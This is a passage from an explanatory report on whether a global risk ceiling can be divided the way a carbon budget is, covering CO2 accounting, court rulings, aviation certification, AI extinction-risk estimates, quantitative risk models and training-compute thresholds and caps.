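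Some conclusions hold for every estimate in the table. Friedlingstein calculates that reaching net zero in 2050 would mean cutting emissions by about 1.7 GtCO2 every year, roughly as much as fossil emissions fell during the 2020 pandemic. The world would still emit about 520 GtCO2 before then, more than twice the largest 1.5°C budget. Even net zero by 2040 would be too late to limit warming to 1.5°C unless removals exceeded emissions afterwards, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025).

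*An actionable climate target* (Geden, 2016) proposes making zero emissions the main goal instead. Anyone can check whether a country, city or company is moving towards zero, and the goal doesn't change when scientists revise an aerosol estimate. This is an advantage over a global budget, which by itself doesn't require any particular emitter to do anything.

The world could delay cuts and still meet a net zero date, however. On the straight-line path to zero at the start of 2050, it emits about 504 GtCO2. If emissions instead stay at 42 GtCO2 a year until 2040 and then fall to zero over ten years, it emits about 798 GtCO2. The second path meets the same deadline but causes about 0.13°C more warming.

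## What it takes to divide a global budget

A global carbon budget limits a country only once that country has a share of it. Splitting 130 GtCO2 into shares is meaningful only because of some properties of CO2. A tonne causes about the same warming whoever emits it. Tonnes add up, and people can measure them and trace them to an emitter. One country's emissions barely change how much warming another country's emissions cause. CO2 from burning fossil fuels has all these properties to a good approximation, while CO2 from land has some of them only in part.

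### Interchangeable tonnes

A tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming wherever and whenever it is emitted. If Germany emitted a tonne less and India a tonne more, the global temperature would stay the same. The Paris Agreement makes use of this by letting countries transfer emission reductions to one another. A budget for sulphur dioxide would be much harder to divide, because the effect of the short-lived particles it produces depends on where they form.

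Activities that emit CO2 can have other effects that do depend on where they happen. Clearing a forest in Siberia, unlike clearing one in the Congo, exposes snow, which reflects sunlight and offsets part of the warming from the lost carbon. A budget share measured in tonnes of CO2 does not account for this difference.

Tonnes add up because carbon doesn't vanish. Friedlingstein uses this to check the world's emissions figures:

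imbalance = fossil emissions + land-use emissions − (increase in the air + ocean uptake + land uptake)

With perfect data, the imbalance would be zero. Stations around the world measure the increase in atmospheric CO2 directly, and each extra part per million represents 7.8 GtCO2, so governments could not hide very large emissions for long. But the check can't show which country omitted emissions, and smaller omissions could be mistaken for errors in the estimates of ocean and land uptake.

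The warming from CO2 adds up too, as long as it is proportional to total emissions. Countries that emit 100, 200 and 300 GtCO2 cause about 0.045, 0.09 and 0.135°C, and together they cause 0.27°C. Damage does not add up this way. If damage rises with the square of warming, and a country that causes 1°C by itself does one unit of damage, then two such countries together cause 2°C and four units. Physics gives no basis for assigning the extra two units to either country, which is a good reason to divide tonnes rather than damage.

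### Whose emissions they are

Statisticians calculate most fossil CO2 emissions from fuel use instead of measuring them at the chimney. They multiply the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content and convert the result into CO2. Companies and tax offices keep good records of fuel, and the carbon content of a given fuel varies little. Friedlingstein and colleagues start from a dataset based largely on UN energy statistics and replace its figures where better ones exist, such as those in the official reports of developed countries.

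Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at ±8% for fossil CO2 emissions and ±70% for those from land use. Their estimates for 2025 are 38.9 ± 3.1 GtCO2 from fossil fuels and industry and 4.1 ± 2.9 GtCO2 from land use. Land use accounted for about a tenth of the total, but its uncertainty is almost as large as that of fossil fuels and industry.

Researchers can also check national figures against atmospheric measurements. In *National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025*, Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2026) compare countries' reports with atmospheric inversions, which estimate sources and sinks from measured concentrations. Such comparisons matter most for methane, which Forster and colleagues note that countries tend to underreport.

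Assigning a tonne of CO2 to a country also requires an accounting convention. If a Chinese mill makes steel for a car sold in France, territorial accounting assigns the emissions to China and consumption accounting assigns them to France. Both methods give the same world total, provided every country uses the same one. If China used consumption accounting and France used territorial accounting, neither would count the steel's emissions. International flights and shipping pose a similar problem because they happen largely outside any country's territory. Friedlingstein estimates their emissions separately.

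### How countries affect one another's shares

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Brazil causes the same warming whether or not Japan meets its target, because warming rises linearly with total emissions. This would not hold near an abrupt threshold in the climate.

Countries still affect one another in other ways. If Europe burns less oil, the price falls and other countries may burn more. That changes how many tonnes they emit, but not how much warming each tonne causes, and a cap on every country's emissions would prevent it. Methane is a harder problem because a country that fails to cut its methane shrinks the global CO2 budget. If governments divide only CO2, every other country bears part of the loss.

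Governments also need to fix the shares at one date. Suppose two countries with equal populations have a joint budget of 100 GtCO2, and one emits 40 and the other 10, leaving 50. If they split the remainder equally, the larger emitter ends up with 65 in total and the smaller one with 35. Applying population shares every year to the newest estimate of the remaining budget has the same effect, because countries that emitted more in the meantime don't get a smaller share of what is left.

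### The gap in land accounting

Forests are taking up extra CO2, largely because plants grow faster when the air contains more of it. Scientific accounts, including those behind carbon budgets, treat this uptake as natural and count only the direct effects of human activity, such as felling, planting and regrowth after a harvest. National inventories, the emissions reports that governments submit to the UN, generally count all the CO2 that "managed" land absorbs, whatever the cause.

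Governments decide for themselves which land is managed, and most include all their forests, according to *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks* (Allen, Frame and colleagues, 2025). The convention exists because foresters can measure how much a forest has grown, but not how much it would have grown without the extra CO2.

Whether land use counts as adding CO2 to the air depends on which of the two methods is used. Forster and colleagues find that over the past decade, land absorbed 3.8 GtCO2 a year according to inventories but emitted 5 GtCO2 a year according to scientific accounts. The gap, calculated from unrounded figures, is 8.9 GtCO2 a year, more than a fifth of the world's CO2 emissions. It is the main reason total greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 were only 45.7 GtCO2e in the inventories, compared with 56.3 GtCO2e in the scientific accounts.

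Most of the gap comes from definitions. Grassi, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories*, found a difference of 6.7 GtCO2 a year for 2000–2020. Using 16 vegetation models, they estimated that managed forests absorbed 6.4 GtCO2 a year because of changes in the environment. Adding this to the scientific accounts reduced the gap to 0.3 GtCO2 a year. That figure slightly overstates the agreement, because some remaining differences offset each other. The scientific accounts generally show more emissions from deforestation than the inventories do, but after the adjustment they often show more forest uptake as well.

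Comparing a scientific budget with inventory emissions makes the budget seem to last longer:

| | Scientific accounts | National inventories |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from land use (GtCO2 a year) | +5 | −3.8 |
| Total CO2 emissions (GtCO2 a year) | 42 | about 33 |
| Apparent life of the 1.5°C budget | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Apparent life of the 2°C budget | 25 years | 32 years |

The extra seven years for 2°C do not exist, because the budget already accounts for natural uptake through the TCRE. A government that subtracts its forests' natural uptake from its emissions, then compares the result with a carbon budget, counts the same uptake twice. Grassi and colleagues warn that without an adjustment, countries' collective progress towards the Paris goals would look better than it is.

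The alternative is to convert the budget to the inventory rules. Gidden, Gasser and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks*, recalculated 914 of the IPCC's scenarios this way. Total CO2 emissions up to net zero fell by 15–18%, and in the 1.5°C scenarios net zero came one to five years earlier. The temperatures didn't change, because the same amount of each gas still enters the atmosphere.

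A rough calculation for 2°C gives a similar answer. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the 1,050 GtCO2 budget lasts 50 years. If the gap of 8.9 GtCO2 a year also shrinks steadily to zero over that time, it adds up to about 220 GtCO2. The budget would then be about 830 GtCO2 in inventory terms.

The gap depends on how much CO2 the whole world emits, so no fixed conversion would work. In the 1.5°C scenarios, Gidden and colleagues find that it nearly disappears by the 2050s or 2060s, as CO2 levels stop rising and the boost to plant growth fades. Forested countries get credit for more uptake in their inventories when the world emits more, but they lose some of that credit if global emissions fall, and could then miss their targets without having changed anything themselves. Inventory accounting therefore makes a budget harder to divide, because each country's result depends partly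 on what other countries emit.

Counting natural uptake as removals also weakens the meaning of net zero. After emissions stop, natural uptake offsets the delayed warming from the ocean. Allen and colleagues consider the extreme case in which governments count all uptake by land and ocean as removals. "Net zero" would then only hold the CO2 concentration steady, and the delayed warming would continue at about 0.3% of the existing warming each year, or 0.45°C a century at 1.5°C of warming. Present inventories count much less uptake than this, but Allen and colleagues report that some countries have already used such uptake to declare themselves net zero.

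The choice of method also affects fairness. Gidden and colleagues note that about 60% of the past difference is in developing countries, so removing the credit would seriously affect many of them. The University of Reading's *Redefining net zero will not stop global warming* points out that a country like the UK, with large past emissions and few forests, depends on other countries to maintain theirs. This is a good argument for paying countries to protect forests, but it does little to justify letting the forests' carbon uptake cancel fossil emissions, since the budget already counts that uptake. Allen and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately.

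### The missing sharing rule

The Paris Agreement contains neither a carbon budget nor a rule for dividing one. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries "assigned amounts" of emissions, but these were the result of bargaining and were not derived from a temperature limit. Under Paris, each country chooses its own pledge, which is meant to reflect its highest possible ambition and its responsibilities and capabilities. A stocktake every five years assesses countries' collective progress. If the pledges allow too much emission in total, the agreement doesn't specify who must cut more.

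The main proposals would divide the budget equally per person, in proportion to present emissions, in favour of countries that emitted less in the past or are poorer, or according to where cuts cost least. Choosing among them is an ethical and political decision. Physics can't settle it, because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming however the budget is divided.

The shares must add up to no more than the budget. A rich country might prefer shares based on present emissions, and a poor, populous one might prefer equal shares per person. Each could defend its choice, but if every country used the rule that suited it best, their shares would add up to more than the budget.

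### Carbon budgets in court

Courts have accepted that a global budget can be divided into national shares, but they have been reluctant to set the shares themselves. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the question most closely, in a 2021 ruling on complaints that the country's climate law was too weak. It accepted that scientists can convert a temperature limit into a global amount of CO2, and that each state can then have a share of it.

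The judges took their national figure from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel that advises the government. The council had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 GtCO2 from 2020. It based this on a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C and a share for Germany equal to its 1.1% of the world's population, which implies a global budget of about 610 GtCO2. The court estimated that the climate law allowed just over 6 GtCO2 by 2030, which would have left less than 1 GtCO2, enough for barely another year.

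The judges still declined to treat 6.7 GtCO2 as an exact limit. The IPCC had reported that uncertainty about the climate's response could change the global budget by 400 GtCO2 in either direction. Germany's 1.1% share of that is 4.4 GtCO2, about two thirds of its budget. The judges also noted that other sharing rules were possible and that the constitution didn't prescribe one.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the country could escape a duty to cut emissions because nobody could determine its share of the budget. The true budget might as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger, so lawmakers had to take the estimate into account. The court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that the law failed because it contained too little detail about cuts after 2030. Buser (2021)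 argues in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* that uncertainty about the national budget kept the court's order rather limited.

Three years later, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women won a case against Switzerland. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the country had violated their right to respect for private and family life. The association had estimated a Swiss budget from 2020 of 0.44 GtCO2 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 0.33 GtCO2 for an 83% chance. Each figure is 0.11% of the corresponding global budget in AR6, in line with Switzerland's share of the world's population. At the planned rate of emissions cuts, the larger budget would run out around 2034.

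The Swiss government replied that no established method existed for calculating a national budget. The judges were not convinced that a country could regulate its emissions effectively without quantifying a limit, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". But they didn't adopt the association's figures or its sharing rule, and they left each state to define its own path to carbon neutrality. A court order based on those figures would soon have been out of date, because the same 0.11% of the 2026 budget for a 67% chance is only 0.09 GtCO2.

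It remains unclear what kind of budget the judgment requires. Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary forum, notes that the term can simply mean a cap that fits a state's own targets. In *Rule 9.2 Communication from NGOs* (2025), campaign groups argue for a stricter reading, under which Switzerland must calculate a fair share of the effort needed for 1.5°C. The judges' references to equity give this reading some support. The wording of the court's test favours the looser reading, because it also accepts other methods of quantifying emissions and targets tied to national goals. After losing the case, the government again cited the lack of an agreed method, according to the association's own submission, KlimaSeniorinnen (2025).

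Dividing a budget among companies is harder still. In November 2024, a Dutch appeals court accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but overturned an order to cut them by 45%. The judges could not derive a figure for one company from a global average. They also reasoned that if Shell merely stopped reselling other producers' fuel, its competitors would take over the trade.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It treated 1.5°C as the main goal countries had agreed on and found that governments have limited freedom in choosing their pledges. It also accepted that scientists can determine each state's past and present contribution to global emissions. But it set no national budgets, and it left courts to establish case by case whether a state's conduct had caused a particular harm.

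In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a case about Norwegian oil exploration that before approving production, a state must estimate the emissions from burning the oil, including oil burned abroad. The court found, however, that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights. Emissions from exported oil are already included in the importing country's inventory. Counting them again does no harm when a government is assessing a project, but a divided budget that also assigned them to the producing country would count the same tonne against two countries.

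### Conditions for a divisible budget

Fossil CO2 comes close to meeting all of the following conditions except the last. Anyone who proposes to divide a ceiling on AI risk can test the proposal against the same list:

1. Scientists can convert the global limit into a total amount, with an error small enough for the total to be useful.
2. Every unit has about the same effect, whoever produces it.
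3. The units add up, so that the parties' amounts together equal the global total.
4. Outsiders can measure or check each party's amount in time to act on it.
5. A common rule assigns each unit to exactly one party.
6. One party's units don't change the effect of another's.
7. The parties accept shares that add up to no more than the total, and somebody can hold them to those shares.

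## Dividing a ceiling on AI risk as a probability

The most direct way to turn a risk ceiling into a risk budget is to set a maximum probability of catastrophe and give each developer, model or year a share of it. This is easier in one respect than dividing a limit on warming, because the ceiling is already a probability and doesn't need an equivalent of the TCRE to convert it into another unit. But a developer can't measure its probability of causing a catastrophe the way a country can measure its fuel use, and that probability can change when its rivals change their behaviour.

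### Proposed ceilings

Few people have put a number on the ceiling. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make a detailed case for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from the most capable AI systems. In one example, an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The paper leaves both figures open and argues that regulators are the most legitimate body to set them.

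Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a leading AI textbook, derives figures for acceptable AI risk from nuclear power. As Koch reports in *Germansplaining*, a newspaper column, he reasons that society accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI. Some company heads put the chance of extinction closer to one in ten, ten million times higher. In a different version, quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell uses one in ten million a year for a meltdown and between one in 100 million and one in a billion for extinction, and calls present systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

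The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different periods. One in ten is ten million times one in 100 million. But one in ten spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Russell may have had a yearly rate like that in mind. A ceiling without a stated period can be misread by a factor of a hundred, even by people who agree about the risk from AI.

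Copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle the number either. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators accept a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for an individual. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

AI companies have mostly avoided the question. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define the thresholds by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management frameworks and may undermine them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's policy a score of 7% for setting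 a risk tolerance. It recommends that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

### Ord's risk budget

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a budget for all existential risks, including those from AI. By existential risks he means risks of extinction, or of a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of such a catastrophe within 100 years at one in six, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his argument that humanity needs "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and should treat risk as a non-renewable resource.

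Ord's reason is that even a low risk adds up if it never falls. At 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. But if each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last, the total is finite:

1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 10%

The chance of surviving every century is then about 90.5%, slightly above 90% because a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects can happen only once. The first century uses a tenth of the budget. According to the post, a constant risk would also be enough if it were low enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

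A ceiling on AI risk, expressed as a probability, looks a lot like a carbon budget, with a fixed total that generations use up over time. But CO2 emitted in 2026 will still be warming the planet in 2126, whereas a risk that people ran in 2026 and survived is over.

Suppose a society sets a 1% risk ceiling for a century and uses half of it in the first fifty years. If nothing has gone wrong, the people alive then can keep to the original plan and allow themselves 0.5%, or they can reason that the earlier danger has passed and allow themselves a fresh 1%. Nothing physical prevents the second choice, but if every generation made it, the total risk would climb towards 100%. Ord's budget runs down only if people agree to keep counting past risks that caused no harm.

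The same problem makes it hard to detect when a developer takes more than its share of the allowed risk. A country's excess CO2 emissions add to a total that scientists can measure, but a developer that takes a 1% chance of catastrophe and gets lucky looks just like one that took no chance. A model that anyone can download is a partial exception, because copies remain in circulation and the danger recurs every year.

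### How aircraft certification divides a risk

Aviation regulators have divided a probability in this way since the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how British regulators did it for Concorde:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and so allowed such failures to cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours.
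3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share.

The limit for each of these "failure conditions", per flight hour, is therefore:

1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The number 100 was an assumption that saved manufacturers from analysing every hazard together. The FAA and its European counterpart still use the resulting figure.

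No manufacturer can test for a failure that occurs once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead test parts that fail much more often and combine the results. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one in every hundred failures of the first pump also disables the second, the chance is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

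For this reason the FAA asks manufacturers to look for causes that could disable several systems at once, such as fire, bird strikes, leaking fluid or a maintenance error repeated on each system. It also generally doesn't accept designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The division works because one manufacturer controls all of the roughly one hundred shares and one agency checks them. If a system turns out less reliable than planned, the manufacturer can add a backup. The parts are well understood, and decades of service records show how often they fail. Time pressure on the maker of the electrical system also doesn't make the hydraulics more dangerous.

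Even with these advantages, the FAA places limited trust in the numbers. It says that they aren't goals for the accident rate and that meeting them isn't enough to prove a design safe. For complex systems that nobody can test in every state, it accepts a rigorous development process to minimise design errors. It exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment. AI has more in common with these cases than with the pumps.

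Another difference is that aviation limits a rate, not a total. A limit of one accident per 10 million flight hours allows ten accidents a year if airlines fly 100 million hours, and twenty if they fly twice as much. Nuclear limits similarly apply to each plant. In Britain, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The world has roughly 440 power reactors. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of at least one meltdown would be about 0.04% a year, and building more reactors would raise it.

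Governments can accept that each extra flight or power station adds to the total risk of an accident, because the harm from each accident is limited and each addition brings benefits. A ceiling on the risk of human extinction has to apply to the total, so a new AI developer's share of the allowed risk would have to come from the other developers' shares.

### Shares for developers and years

If n developers each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given period, and their risks are independent, the total risk is:

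1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten developers at 0.1% each, this gives a total of 0.996%, or about 1%. If all ten would fail in exactly the same circumstances, for example because they trained their models in the same flawed way, the total is only 0.1%. The actual total is probably between these two figures, since the leading developers use similar methods but don't run identical systems.

A regulator wouldn't need to know exactly how correlated the developers' risks are. Adding up their probabilities can overstate the total risk but can't understate it, provided that every possible catastrophe is counted in at least one developer's figure. Ten shares of 0.1% would therefore keep the world within a 1% ceiling, although they would be ten times stricter than necessary if the developers could only fail together. However, if two companies' systems are harmless separately but dangerous when they interact,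 each company could leave that danger out of its own estimate, and the sum could then be too low.

Risks add up over time as well. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century, assuming it stays constant:

| Yearly ceiling for the world | Yearly share for each of ten developers | Total risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
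| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 0.0001% |

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids, at one in 10,000 per century. A ceiling of one in a million a year would therefore let AI add about as much risk as nature does. If ten developers each released five models a year, each model's equal share would be one in 50 million.

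The arithmetic is simple and would work for any ceiling, but it assumes that p belongs to one developer.

### How developers change one another's risk

A tonne of CO2 from Brazil causes the same warming whatever Japan does, but the risk from one AI developer depends partly on what its competitors do. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell describes companies that neglect the problem of controlling their systems because they have to release the next version before a competitor does. He says a company head who held back a release until the problem was solved would lose the business and be fired by investors. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally".

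Racing between developers can therefore push one of them over its share without any change in its own plans. If a company would run a 0.1% risk with a year of testing but a 0.3% risk with three months, a rival that forces it to take the shorter time triples the company's risk. Forested countries have a similar problem under inventory accounting, but governments could fix that problem by changing the accounting rule.

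A ceiling that bound every developer would reduce the pressure to race, much as a cap on all countries stops one country's cuts from leading to higher emissions elsewhere. Russell says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does. His account supports a common ceiling, but it also gives reason to doubt that developers would keep to their shares if a single large developer stayed outside.

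Copying also makes it hard to assign the risk. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1% a year, and company A releases a model that raises it to 2%. Company B then releases a model that is just as helpful to attackers, and the chance stays at 2%. B can claim that it added nothing because A's model was already available, but A can now make the same claim because B's model exists. If both claims are accepted, each company's share of the risk is zero even though the total has doubled.

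Koessler and colleagues identify this as an unsolved problem of baselines. They would usually measure how much a system increases harms that people already commit without AI. It isn't clear whether the baseline should include the company's existing systems, its competitors' existing systems or the systems competitors are expected to release soon. If it includes competitors' expected releases, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator could measure every company against a world without advanced AI, but then the same percentage point would count against both A and B, and the shares would add up to more than the real increase.

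Some systems also lower the risk from others. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them before an attacker's model finds them, so withholding it could raise the total risk. A carbon budget can credit removals because a tonne removed roughly cancels a tonne emitted anywhere, but the value of a defensive model depends on who gets it first and what the attackers have.

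### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of the total risk vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and many may think differently now.

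Over a whole century, a constant risk matters less than its yearly rate, so it helps to put these on the same basis:

| Estimate | Approximate risk per year | Compared with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% in ten years | more than 1% | over 100 times too high |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 4 times too high |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | half the ceiling |

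Developers could continue and even double the risk if the lowest estimate is right, but would have to stop or become a hundred times safer if the highest is. These estimates span a factor of 200, whereas the *likely* range for the TCRE spans a little more than a factor of two.

More opinions won't narrow the range of estimates much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates generated by the models, but they were trained on human writing that includes many such forecasts, so their agreement with some humans is weak evidence. People also have different outcomes in mind. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another, which a ceiling on extinction risk alone wouldn't cover. According to NDTV, Russell called on governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

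### Building an estimate from its parts

Some researchers are trying to replace overall guesses with models of particular dangers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the harm from a type of cyberattack into four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The researchers first use threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for a world with little or no use of AI. They then choose indicators of how much AI helps attackers and use them to adjust the factors. A computer repeatedly draws a random value from each factor's range to produce a range for the total.

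Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The total damage would be $100 million a year. If AI raised the success rate to 8%, the damage would rise to $160 million. But if experts know each of the four original numbers only to within a factor of three, and their errors are independent, the damage before AI's contribution could be anywhere from about $11 million to $900 million. That range is much wider than the $60 million that AI added.

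Experts also have to connect test results to the real world. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot in which experts used models' results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The researchers consider the method promising but stress that a model's capabilities are only an indicator of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites work that uses language models to simulate the experts. Simulation would make estimates cheaper but can't supply missing data about real attacks.

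There is much less data for biological weapons. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates how likely someone is to succeed by following a language model's instructions, by multiplying the chances of success at each step. The result is very sensitive to small errors in those chances. A ten-step process works 11% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance.

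The method then weights success by the expected number of deaths, based on past biological weapons, and assumes 30 attempts per year, the number of mass murders in 2017. The calculation makes this assumption explicit, so readers can dispute it. The yearly estimate is thirty times too high if only one in thirty such killers would try to use a biological weapon, but it may be too low if AI attracts people who would never have attempted a massacre by other means.

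Neither model covers a loss of control over AI, which accounts for much of the concern about extinction. Researchers can check a model of cyberattacks against events because cyberattacks happen every day. They have no such record for human extinction, and a long period without one would prove little, because a hundred years without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

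### The case for setting a ceiling anyway

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, but they want companies to start using risk thresholds anyway. Companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. Setting a ceiling in advance makes that decision explicit, and makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an inconvenient estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

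A common unit can also help a company direct effort to where it does the most good. If the company finds that its models add ten times as many expected deaths through biological attacks as through cyberattacks, it has a reason to move safety staff from cyber to biological risks. Such comparisons can hold even when the estimated totals are far off. A safeguard that halves the number of successful attackers halves the risk whether it started at 1% or 0.01%, although it would save a hundred times as many lives in the first case.

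The main danger is that a strict limit rewards low estimates. A company that needs to show a risk below one in 100,000 can usually find an assumption that gets it there. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. These measures would reduce deliberate bias, but they wouldn't help much if all the assessors were equally ignorant.

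For now, a numerical ceiling is more useful as a standard for argument than as an allowance that developers could use up or trade, because an allowance would give a company credit for a risk estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities when deciding whether to train or release a model.

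## Training compute and model capability as substitutes for measured AI risk

A carbon budget works because tonnes of CO2 can stand in for degrees of warming and are easier to count. An AI developer's probability of causing a catastrophe is too uncertain to divide directly, but a ceiling on AI risk might still work if a countable quantity could stand in for that probability. The quantity would have to rise with the danger, and the relation between them would have to stay stable for at least a few years.

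The two main candidates to substitute for measured AI risk are training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and the capability of the finished model. Lawmakers already use training compute, and OpenAI proposed limits on capability in November 2026.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A common approximation is:

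training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve that prediction. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

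An inspector could check a training compute figure against the hardware. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives an estimate of compute, much as multiplying the amount of fuel burned by its carbon content helps estimate CO2 emissions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 25,000 of them would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. They would draw roughly 35 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Governments could also track chip sales, since few companies can make such chips.

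The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A California law sets the threshold for "frontier models" at 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds determine which models get extra scrutiny, and neither law limits how much compute a developer may use.

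### Caps and tradable allowances

Some proposals would cap training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the cap, so a secret project to exceed it would be either very slow or large enough to find.

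That cap applies to each training run. To get something like a carbon budget, governments would have to limit the total computation used for training worldwide. Suppose they allowed 10²⁷ operations a year and divided them equally among ten companies, giving each 10²⁶. A company that needed less could sell the rest, as power stations sell CO2 allowances in the EU's emissions trading system. Each operation would count against the share of the company that ran the chips, and inspectors could check how much each company had used.

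But unlike tonnes of CO2, training operations aren't interchangeable. A company could spend its 10²⁶ operations on one large model or on ten models of 10²⁵. If only the large one can design a dangerous virus, the same allowance produces very different risks. Trading would make this worse, because one company could buy all ten shares and train a model with ten times the compute that a single share permits, whereas buying CO2 allowances doesn't make any tonne more harmful. A compute market would therefore need a cap on each training run as well as on the total.

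It's also unclear what period the compute total should cover. CO2 emitted in 1990 is still warming the planet, whereas the compute used to train a model that nobody uses any more has no further effect. A yearly limit therefore seems more sensible than a cumulative one, although a model trained this year may remain in use, or be held by thieves, for many years.

### How a fixed compute cap loses force

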